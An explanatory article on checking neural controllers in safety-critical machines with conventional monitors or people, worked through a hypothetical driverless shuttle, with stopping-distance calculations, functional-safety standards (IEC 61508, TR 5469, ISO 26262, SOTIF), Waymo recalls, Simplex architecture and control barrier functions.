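# Checking Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems with Conventional Programs or People

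## Why a neural network needs a check from outside

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from training examples, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that an engineer wrote. Neural networks now control vehicles, aircraft and other machines. A trained network whose outputs steer a machine, or feed directly into its control, is a *neural controller*. Nobody can fully verify in advance how a neural controller will behave, so engineers pair it with a *monitor*, which checks the network while the machine runs and intervenes when an output is dangerous. The monitor can be a second trained network, a person, or a *conventional* program, which engineers write from a specification without training it on data.

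The practice comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with the parts of a machine that must work correctly to keep people from harm. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) uses the emergency stop as an example. The field's basic standard, IEC 61508, applies to all industries. A later technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469, discusses how the field's ideas carry over to trained networks. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

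A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries staff around a closed industrial site at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its neural controller turns camera images into steering and drive commands. On a stop command, the shuttle cuts drive power at once, so that it can't keep accelerating during the 0.3 s its brakes take to build up. It then slows at 4 m/s². If it loses no speed while the brakes build up, it covers 10 × 0.3 = 3 m in that time and another 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m while braking, so it stops in 15.5 m and 2.8 s. The 15.5 m does not include the distance the shuttle travels before the monitor detects a problem. Standing still is the shuttle's *safe state*, a condition in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small.

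### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. Much of the field follows the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the actual or supposed cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time and becomes active only when it produces an error. Many errors never reach the outside of the system.

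Suppose the shuttle's training images showed people standing and walking but nobody crouching. That gap is a fault, and it stays dormant until a worker kneels on the roadway. The network then computes that the road is clear, which is an error, and outputs a command to keep driving. Whether this output counts as a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The network has failed as a component, but for the shuttle as a whole the wrong output is still an internal error, because the shuttle has not yet hit anyone. A monitor has to intervene before that error causes the shuttle to fail. Avižienis and colleagues call the general aim of avoiding service failures when faults are present fault tolerance.

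Machine-learning specialists and safety engineers use the word "error" differently, which causes confusion when they work together. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out that in machine-learning theory "error" means a distance between functions. Estimation error, for instance, is the distance that results from the training data being only a sample of all possible inputs. Practitioners also use "error rate" to mean the share of wrong outputs on a set of test examples, which a safety engineer would call a rate of component failures.

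### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Engineers can't predict when one will happen, but they can measure how often it happens across many parts, and two separate parts rarely fail at the same moment. A *systematic* failure is built in by the design, specification or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 describes it as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Removing it requires a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or similar factors, so replacing the part with a new one of the same type doesn't help. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, work on functional safety began with random hardware failures and shifted its focus to systematic ones once software took over safety functions.

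A neural controller can fail in both ways. The chips it runs on can break, although research cited in the same text suggests that deep networks are fairly robust to transient bit flips. Their wrong outputs, however, are systematic. Once trained, many networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", but the chance enters during training, for example through the sample of data, and in the statistics that engineers later use to describe a network's performance over many inputs. A figure such as "wrong in one situation out of 10,000" describes how often the shuttle meets a situation that its network gets wrong, and does not mean that a second attempt at the same situation would probably succeed.

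Running a second copy of the network on another computer protects the shuttle against a broken chip but not against bad training. Suppose each of two computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down during a shift, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both break down is the product, 1 in 100 million, so the second computer greatly reduces the risk from breakdowns. Now suppose both run the same network, which gives a dangerous output in 1 situation out of 10,000. Both give the same output for the same image, so both are wrong in 1 situation out of 10,000, as often as one computer alone would be.

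Two copies of a network with a camera each will disagree now and then, because they never receive quite the same image and tiny changes to an image can flip a network's output. But no designer can count on that disagreement, because the crouching worker who misled the first copy is in front of the second one too.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, predicted the pickup's motion wrongly and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had a rider on board and nobody was hurt, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the regulator, covered 444 driving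 systems and estimated that 100 per cent of them had the defect. Waymo gave no cause in that filing, so the case does not prove that a neural network erred, and a hand-written prediction routine copied into 444 cars would also have repeated its mistake.

Later recalls fit the same pattern. After Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, the company traced the defect to its software releases from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November 2025, which affected any car running them, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Updating the software does not always stop the violations. US regulators opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and most of the school-bus violations behind it happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

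Waymo's software has also had persistent trouble with closed freeway lanes. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, because the software could take a car into a closed construction zone and keep driving. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars passing ramp-closure signs on the way in. Waymo issued another recall in November, apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, after eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. This conventional restriction works without anyone having to find out what the software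 gets wrong.

### Why more testing does not remove the need

A trained network needs a monitor partly because its faults are harder to find before it goes into service than those of conventional software. Testing conventional software works reasonably well because engineers can write down what the program must do, trace each statement to a piece of code and test it. For a trained network, the training data takes the place of the specification, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text describes several problems that result. Engineers cannot trace a behaviour back to an individual statement. Fixing one fault may also affect other behaviour. If the shuttle's engineers add a thousand images of crouching people, retraining may change how the network treats crates or dogs, and nobody can test the effect of those images separately. Good test coverage is also harder to achieve. The structure of an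 ordinary program corresponds to some degree with the structure of the problem, so a tester can work through both, but most trained models lack this correspondence.

Statistical testing can give a confidence interval for the network's rate of wrong outputs, but not a hard upper bound. Even the interval holds only while the situations on site resemble those in the test data. The shuttle also cannot rely on the network to signal its own errors, because networks that classify images often fail without warning, giving a wrong output with high confidence.

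For these reasons TR 5469 prefers an architecture that tolerates failures to only improving the network. Conventional programs also have systematic failures. Programmers misread specifications and forget cases, and a monitor with a forgotten case will miss it every time. But engineers have decades of practice in finding such mistakes, and a rule about distance and speed is unlikely to go wrong merely because a training set contained no kneeling people.

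### Redundancy, diagnosis and what a monitor sets off

*Redundancy* is a second means of doing the job, such as an aircraft's second engine. *Diagnosis* is detecting that the first means has failed, as with the oil-pressure light in a car.

Comparing copies can provide both. If two computers run the shuttle's network and their outputs differ, one of them has probably broken, though the mismatch does not reveal which. A third computer and a majority vote settle that too. Against bad training the whole arrangement is useless, because three identical copies vote unanimously for the wrong output. (Networks that different teams trained on different data are no longer copies, and how far their mistakes coincide is a question of independence.)

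A monitor by itself only diagnoses problems. The mildest response it can trigger is an alarm, which changes nothing until a person acts on it. At 10 m/s, the shuttle travels another 10 m for every second the person takes to respond.

The monitor can also limit the output. Near a loading dock, for example, it caps the speed at 3 m/s and lets slower commands through unchanged. The cap has to take effect more than 14 m before the dock, because the shuttle, travelling at 10 m/s, covers 3 m while its brakes build up and about 11.4 m more while braking to 3 m/s.

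The most drastic response is a handover, in which the monitor rejects the network's output altogether and a *fallback* takes over. The fallback may be a simpler controller or a fixed action such as switching off the power. For the shuttle, it is to cut drive power and brake. This combines diagnosis with redundancy, although the fallback replaces only part of the job, since a stationary shuttle is safe but carries nobody anywhere. The handover must also happen while the safe state is still within reach, so recognising the kneeling worker at 12 m is too late, even with complete certainty.

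### Missed detections and false alarms

A monitor can fail to flag a dangerous output from the network (a *missed detection*) or intervene when the output was safe (a *false alarm*). Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other, because most monitors essentially compare some measurement with a threshold, and the measurements for safe and dangerous outputs overlap.

The shuttle could have a monitor that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and brakes when the reading falls below a threshold. The readings follow a bell curve centered on the true distance, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The monitor takes one reading in each of two situations. In the dangerous one, the obstacle is 15.5 m away, the shortest distance at which braking still works, and the network would keep driving. In the safe one, the obstacle is 18.5 m away and the network is about to brake without the monitor.

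| Scatter of readings | Threshold | Missed detection at 15.5 m | False alarm at 18.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 17 m | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 m | 18 m | 0.6% | 31% |
| 0.5 m | 17 m | 0.13% | 0.13% |

Moving the threshold out by a metre cuts missed detections to a tenth but causes an emergency stop in nearly a third of safe approaches. Only the better sensor in the last row improves both figures, because it distinguishes the two situations more reliably. Without better information, a designer can reduce one kind of mistake only by making the other more often.

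Setting the monitor's threshold as cautiously as possible causes many needless stops because dangerous outputs are rare, even though a missed stop may kill someone. If 1 decision in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor raises a false alarm in 1 safe decision out of 1,000, it stops the shuttle needlessly about 100 times for every justified stop. Standing passengers fall, and staff start looking for a way to turn the monitor off. TR 5469 describes a related problem with crude limits, which restrain the network so much that the machine ends up behaving like the limiter and loses the benefit of having a network.

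The designer of the shuttle's monitor must therefore decide whether it can be a fixed rule, a conventional program or a person, or whether judging a neural controller takes another neural network. The designer must also decide how independent of the controller the monitor needs to be, since both may rely on the same camera when it is facing a low sun.

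## Deciding what may serve as the check: what safety standards accept

The shuttle's designer first has to decide which part of the shuttle performs the *safety function*, which IEC 61508 defines as a function that achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. Here the event is hitting a person on the roadway, and the function is to stop in time. Either the neural controller performs it by recognising the person and braking, or something separate performs it regardless of what the controller commands.

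IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. Safety functions belong to the second step. If the shuttle could do its job at walking pace behind a fence, the designer might not need an elaborate monitor.

### Monitors and supervisors in TR 5469

TR 5469 allows engineers to build the monitor with or without AI. If they use AI, they have to justify the choice by the level of independence between the monitor and the network it checks, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text. The clause sets no such condition for a conventional monitor. This makes sense because two trained networks may share data, labelling rules and blind spots. But a conventional monitor can also depend on the network. If the shuttle's program brakes only for obstacles that the neural controller reports, it will miss the kneeling worker when the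 controller does.

An annex to TR 5469 interprets the software techniques of IEC 61508 for AI. These include a diverse monitor in the same computer as the function it watches, a diverse monitor in a separate computer, and diverse redundancy, in which a second version of the software implements either the same safety requirements or different ones. The annex interprets these diverse techniques together. The monitor may be a traditionally developed mechanism, or another AI technology that is trained differently or uses a different kind of algorithm. Several diverse networks may also vote. Designers should also consider differences in training data and hardware.

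However, a designer who wants to use a second network as the monitor can't justify it just by citing this table. A note limits the annex to AI elements that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards, and a deep network is unlikely to be one. The 2010 software part of IEC 61508 also recommends against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at the three highest of the four safety integrity levels, though that entry is under review.

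TR 5469 lists four points for developers of any monitor to consider: which of the network's faults it detects, how those faults appear at runtime, how well different monitors perform, and which intervention avoids both the fault and the resulting hazard. The second point is the hardest for the shuttle. Because the network may give no warning when it is wrong, the monitor has to examine the road directly.

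TR 5469 also accepts a person as the "supervisor", whose task is to intervene in critical situations or to acknowledge the system's decisions. A technical supervisor is not always feasible, for instance when the decisions are highly complex, but a person is likely to find those decisions hard to judge too. TR 5469 warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce the risk to a suitable level and can add new risk. In its example, an autonomous vehicle drives carefully because of black ice. The driver doesn't know about the ice, can't see why the vehicle is so cautious, and creates a danger by taking control.

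### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 gives an example classification scheme with two axes. The *usage level* describes how close the AI is to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible case on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network that detects people and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, with no automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty safety sensor to maintenance staff |
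| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates braking logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A driving network whose mistakes make the safety brake act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | A passenger-counting network on its own computer |

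The *technology class* describes how far engineers can assure the AI's safety. They can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. A simple linear function may qualify if an engineer set its parameters by hand. For Class II, those standards are only partly sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce risk enough. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One component can contain several classes. The software libraries that a neural network runs on may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III.

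At level D, designers can apply the existing risk-reduction concepts to all three classes. At every other level, Class II needs a tailored set of requirements. According to TR 5469, no adequate set was known for Class III at those levels as of 2024. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in operation.

Suppose first that the shuttle's network performs the safety function, which puts it at level A1. Nobody can specify completely what a person looks like to a camera, so the designer has to find enough additional methods to argue that the network is Class II. If that argument fails, TR 5469 provides no way to reach an acceptable risk.

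If a laser scanner and a conventional program perform the safety function, braking whenever an object comes within stopping distance regardless of the network's commands, the network moves to level C or D. The difference between these levels matters because no adequate methods are known for a Class III network at level C either.

TR 5469's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often a safety system has to act. A driving network does this. Suppose the scanner and brake have a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance of failing when they need to act, of 1 in 1,000. If the network heads for an obstacle twice a year, the scanner and brake will fail to stop it about once in 500 years. If retraining raises that to 200 times a year, the same scanner and brake will fail to stop it about once in 5 years.

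To claim level D, the designer has to remove this influence. One way is to show that the scanner and brake keep the risk tolerable even with the worst possible network, one that commands full speed towards every person on the site. Under IEC 61508, engineers assess a safety function that has to act more than once a year by its dangerous failures per hour instead of per demand, which suits this case. The network must also be unable to disable the check. TR 5469 mentions separating the two with a sandbox or a hypervisor, which are software barriers between programs on one computer. But it sets no threshold for "sufficient" segregation, so two assessors could reasonably place the same shuttle at different levels.

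*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which concerns AI that helps operators follow a hydrogen leak, shows the appeal of level D. According to its summary of the scheme, designers can implement AI at this level because existing risk-reduction measures apply, and they can keep updating the model online, which helps in complex environments.

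A neural monitor lacks this advantage. If it triggers the brakes, it belongs at A1. If it only supplies a diagnosis, it may belong at A2, though TR 5469 notes that the evaluation can change when safety depends on that diagnosis. The designer then has to justify two networks, one of them inside the safety function.

### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers begin by grading each hazard on its severity (S0 to S3), the exposure to it (E1 to E4) and its controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these grades into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. When no grade is zero, the result depends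 only on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the highest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives QM (quality management), for which ISO 26262 adds no special safety requirements.

If the shuttle ran on public roads, hitting a pedestrian at 36 km/h could be fatal (S3), pedestrians would be common (E4) and no driver would be on board to prevent the collision (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so stopping for pedestrians would be an ASIL D requirement.

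ISO 26262 lets the designer divide such a requirement between two elements, a step it calls decomposition. ASIL D can become C(D) plus A(D), B(D) plus B(D), or D(D) plus QM(D), with the original level in brackets. The last split suits a neural controller. Engineers develop the network under QM(D), and the scanner, program and brake carry D(D). When one element performs the intended function and the other guards it, ISO 26262 recommends giving the guard the higher level, because the guard is usually smaller and simpler.

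The split is valid only if each element can meet the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to show this independence by analysing the failures the two elements could share. Two copies of the same software don't generally qualify. The split also doesn't relax the numerical targets for random hardware failures. The monitor still has to meet ASIL D in full, but the designer puts that effort into a small conventional program instead of a trained network.

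The monitor must be able to meet the safety requirement by itself, as well as being independent. Suppose the shuttle's scanner covers only the lane ahead and the network steers the shuttle onto a pavement. The scanner doesn't meet the requirement for that hazard by itself, so the split fails however independent the scanner is.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents its runtime monitor, FAME, as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. It bases this claim on a documented chain from safety goals through formal specifications to the monitor's verdicts and audit logs. An assessor can use such a chain to check that the monitor does what its specification requires, but would still need separate evidence that the specification covers every dangerous output and that the monitor is independent.

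### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a neural network can fail to detect a worker even when it runs exactly as its engineers built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such *functional insufficiencies*, which it treats as a matter of "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), adds a framework for AI that addresses output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

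*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with the two older standards. They break down the vehicle's safety requirements as ISO 26262 prescribes and assign the AI-related ones to the AI system. They then iterate between the AI system and the whole vehicle's safety concept, because the AI may fall short of what the concept assumed. If the shuttle's network can't recognise kneeling people reliably enough, the designer can lower the shuttle's speed or rely more on the scanner. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) stresses that teams must also define the conditions in which the AI is expected to operate safely and show that the vehicle enforces those limits at runtime. A conventional monitor can enforce some of them, for example by keeping the shuttle parked in fog.

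Abbaspour and his colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that even a network with a QM rating needs this kind of analysis. They examine a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Perception software, often a neural network, judges whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go where manual steering is still necessary.

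The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rated this event QM because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. The SOTIF analysis gave it severity 2 and controllability 2, and ISO 21448 calls for an examination of the remaining risk whenever either grade is above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues then derived a requirement to confirm with diverse sensing that the vehicle is where the feature is allowed to operate. The case is a worked analysis, not a measurement, and they assumed for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk exceeded the acceptance criterion. It still shows that a QM rating by itself does not rule out a hazard.

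The argument also applies to decomposition, although the QM rating arises differently there. In the hands-off case, the rating reflects a judgement about the hazard. In decomposition, the hazard is severe, and the network is rated QM(D) only because another element carries the ASIL D requirement. The designer still has to find out how often and in which situations the network overlooks people, because the monitor has to handle those situations.

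Work has begun on a more quantitative standard under joint Chinese and US leadership. 王 (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, quotes Li Bo of China's automotive standards institute as giving a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving. Engineers would divide this figure among the AI subsystems. At ASIL D, ISO 26262's target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal is below one per 100 million hours. The two figures count different events and can't be compared directly, so a designer should check which one a supplier means by "failure rate".

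### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers use a similar division, which ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017, calls run-time assurance. The standard applies to any function that is too complex to assure by the usual methods, whether or not it was trained on data. The 2021 edition surrounds this complex function with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. When the monitor finds that the aircraft is about to leave predefined limits, the switch hands control to a recovery function. The applicant assures these surrounding parts to the level the hazard requires, and can rely on less evidence about the complex function.

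On the shuttle, the neural controller would be the complex function and the brake would be the recovery function. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its recovery function must be able to fly it, which takes much more conventional engineering than a brake.

The European texts specific to machine learning focus more on how engineers develop the network. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, with a separate section on AI safety risk mitigation. Under the paper, applicants first assure the learning process and make the outputs explainable. They then decide whether the remaining risk requires a dedicated layer of protection, such as run-time monitoring with a conventional backup.

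In 2025 EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and planned a second proposal for 2026 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE, which write engineering standards for aviation, are jointly preparing ED-324/ARP6983 on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on the draft in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. An applicant should therefore agree with the authority on which edition applies before designing a monitor around it.

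### Requirements, guidance and law

A standard binds a company that claims to conform to it, or whose customer or regulator requires it. TR 5469 isn't binding even then, because it is a technical report, which is informative and contains no mandatory requirements, according to *ISO/IEC TR 5469* by the testing company Nemko. A designer can use its levels and classes to organise an argument, but a claim to "comply with TR 5469" proves nothing about the shuttle.

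ISO and IEC are preparing a successor that sets requirements, the technical specification TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 contains the requirements, which also cover conventional safety functions that keep a system with AI safe. The shuttle's scanner performs such a function. Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page of the Serbian standards institute ISS. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* still referred to TS 22440 as a committee draft, so designers can prepare for its requirements but can't yet rely on their wording.

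Before a meeting of the drafting group, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote about its work to a mailing list of safety engineers in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025). He hoped to teach AI developers about requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that a concept is valid. He expected that an engineer who uses AI for safety today would have to defend taking that risk. At some point, an engineer might instead have to defend leaving AI out if it would have prevented an accident.

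The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The Act therefore obliges them to achieve the result and names redundancy as one permitted means. It does not prescribe a conventional monitor. (Article 14 separately requires human oversight.)

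Under the proposal described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the EU AI Act's high-risk rules would have applied only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set fixed dates instead, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws.

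Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft. The Act leaves them to their own sectors' rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account in future. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to those requirements. The designer of a shuttle that never leaves a private site must first find out which product law covers it, because that determines whether Article 15 applies directly.

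Assigning the safety function to a conventional monitor doesn't necessarily take the network outside the Act either. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. A network that can steer a shuttle into a worker arguably meets the second part, even if a laser scanner performs the whole safety function.

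## Limiting the controller with fixed rules and a fallback

Once a laser scanner, a conventional program and the brake perform the shuttle's safety function, the program needs a rule for when to brake. Engineers derive this rule from the physics of the machine, because nobody understands the neural controller well enough to derive it from that. They define the unsafe states, choose a fallback, calculate the states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe, and make the program switch to the fallback before the machine leaves those states.

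### From unsafe states to a switching distance

A *state* is the set of numbers that describes the machine at one moment. While the shuttle drives straight ahead, its state needs only the distance d to the nearest object in its path and its speed v. The state is unsafe if the shuttle touches an object while still moving (d = 0 and v > 0). This definition doesn't depend on the network, so it stays valid when engineers retrain the network.

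Instead of braking like the shuttle, an aircraft can fall back on a fixed manoeuvre. Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a predefined roll and pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The designer also has to check whether the fallback itself is hazardous. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that lands when its camera-based perception fails, and may come down in trees or on a road.

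At speed v, the shuttle's stopping distance is 0.3v + v²/(2 × 4), which gives 15.5 m at 10 m/s and 4.6 m at 5 m/s. The shuttle can still stop in time if d is at least that long.

The monitor has to switch before d falls to 15.5 m, because it runs only every 0.1 s and the network controls the shuttle in between. Suppose the monitor detects a worker at 15.6 m and leaves the network in control. In the worst case, the network accelerates at 2 m/s², the most the drive allows. By the next check, the shuttle has travelled 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m and reached 10.2 m/s. From that speed it needs 10.2 × 0.3 + 10.2²/8 = 16.07 m to stop, but the worker is now only 14.6 m away. To be safe, the monitor has to switch whenever d is below 1.01 + 16.07 ≈ 17.1 m.

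Other assumptions increase this distance further. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one.

| What the designer allows for at 10 m/s | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Stopping only | 15.5 m |
| 0.1 s of acceleration until the next check | 17.1 m |
| A result that arrives one check late | 18.7 m |
| A worker who walks towards the shuttle at 1.5 m/s | 23.3 m |
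| A wet road, on which the shuttle brakes at 2.5 m/s² | 33.8 m |

The third row applies if the check takes almost 0.1 s to compute. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proves a general version of this rule. If a monitor observes the machine at fixed intervals and finishes each calculation within one interval, it has to look ahead by two intervals plus the time the machine needs to reach safety. The designer also has to add the measurement error to every distance in the table, for example 0.5 m if the scanner may read 0.5 m too far.

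The switching distance depends on the speed, so the program should recalculate it at every check. At 5 m/s, the assumptions in the second row give 5.5 m, so a fixed threshold of 17.1 m would stop the shuttle for objects it could approach safely.

Some monitors use only fixed limits, such as a maximum speed, a maximum steering angle or a minimum distance. Engineers call a set of these limits a *safety cage* or safety envelope. The 3 m/s cap near the loading dock is part of one. A cage is easy to write and test, but its designer still has to calculate whether the machine can get within the limit in time.

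### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the best-known form of this arrangement, the *Simplex architecture*. He and his co-workers proposed it in 1994 as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026). The architecture's three parts match the core of run-time assurance in aviation: a high-performance controller that nobody has to verify, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. On the shuttle, these parts are the network, the emergency braking and the program that compares d with the switching distance.

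Sha later generalised the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

The safety argument works from one check to the next. Suppose the shuttle is in a recoverable state now. If it will still be in one at the next check, whatever the network does until then, the network may continue. Otherwise the brake takes over immediately, while it can still stop the shuttle in time. This argument doesn't depend on how good the network is, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. They do have to redo the proof if they fit different tyres.

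*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the traditional design, in which engineers certify the safe controller, the monitor and its switch in advance. The shuttle's rule fits on one line. A program that short might contain no mistakes, and engineers can try to estimate the probability that it has none.

The Simplex architecture has outlasted several generations of controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for machines that use large pretrained models to perceive and plan, and it uses Simplex for the runtime layer.

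### Correcting a command instead of switching controllers

Switching gives the network either full control or none, so the shuttle follows the network at 17.2 m and makes an emergency stop at 17.0 m. A *safety filter* instead leaves the network in control and changes its command only as far as safety requires. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula that gives each state a number h. This number must be zero or more in every state in which the machine may start, and negative in every unsafe state.

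To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the shuttle's brakes act at once. Then h can be the distance that would remain after a full stop, h = d − v²/8. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

Here t is time and dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command, in metres per second. The engineer chooses the positive constant α, in units of 1/s. The condition can be rewritten as dh/dt ≥ −αh, which limits how fast the remaining distance may shrink. With α = 0.5/s, the distance may shrink at up to 10 m/s when h is 20 m, at up to 1 m/s when h is 2 m, and not at all when h is 0. If h starts positive, it can therefore approach zero but never become negative.

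Henzinger and colleagues give the general form ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0. Here x is the state, u is the command, f describes how the state changes without a command, g describes what the command adds, and ∇h is the slope of h in each direction. α can be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest case is multiplication by a constant.

For the shuttle, x consists of d and v, and u is the acceleration a. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed grows at the rate a, so dh/dt = −v − (v/4)a. Solving the condition for a gives a ≤ 4αh/v − 4. At 10 m/s, the filter then permits these accelerations:

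| Distance to the object | h | Highest acceleration, α = 0.5/s | Highest acceleration, α = 2/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5 m | 30 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² (drive limit) |
| 32.5 m | 20 m | 0 | 2 m/s² (drive limit) |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² | 2 m/s² (drive limit) |
| 17.5 m | 5 m | −3 m/s² | 0 |
| 12.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

A small α makes the shuttle slow down early and gently, while a large α lets the network's commands through unchanged for longer but then requires hard braking. Both are safe in theory, because full braking at 4 m/s² always satisfies the condition while h is zero or more. The real shuttle's brakes take 0.3 s to build up and its monitor runs every 0.1 s, so h needs the same kind of margins as the switching distance.

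If the network commands 1 m/s² at 22.5 m and α is 0.5/s, the filter replaces that with −2 m/s² and leaves the steering unchanged. Only one number needs correcting here, so the filter takes the smaller of the two values. When a command has several parts, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the nearest permitted command.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists the filter's drawbacks. For some machines the optimisation has no reliable upper limit on its running time. Near the boundary the filter may switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the brakes and motors. Finding a valid h for a complicated machine with limited brakes and steering is still an open problem. Sometimes no command satisfies every limit, for example when a worker stands ahead and a lorry follows too closely behind,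 so the machine still needs a fallback.

Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the safe controller more weight as the machine nears the boundary. However, the two commands can cancel out. If the network steers left around a pillar and the safe controller steers right, the blended command can send the machine straight into it.

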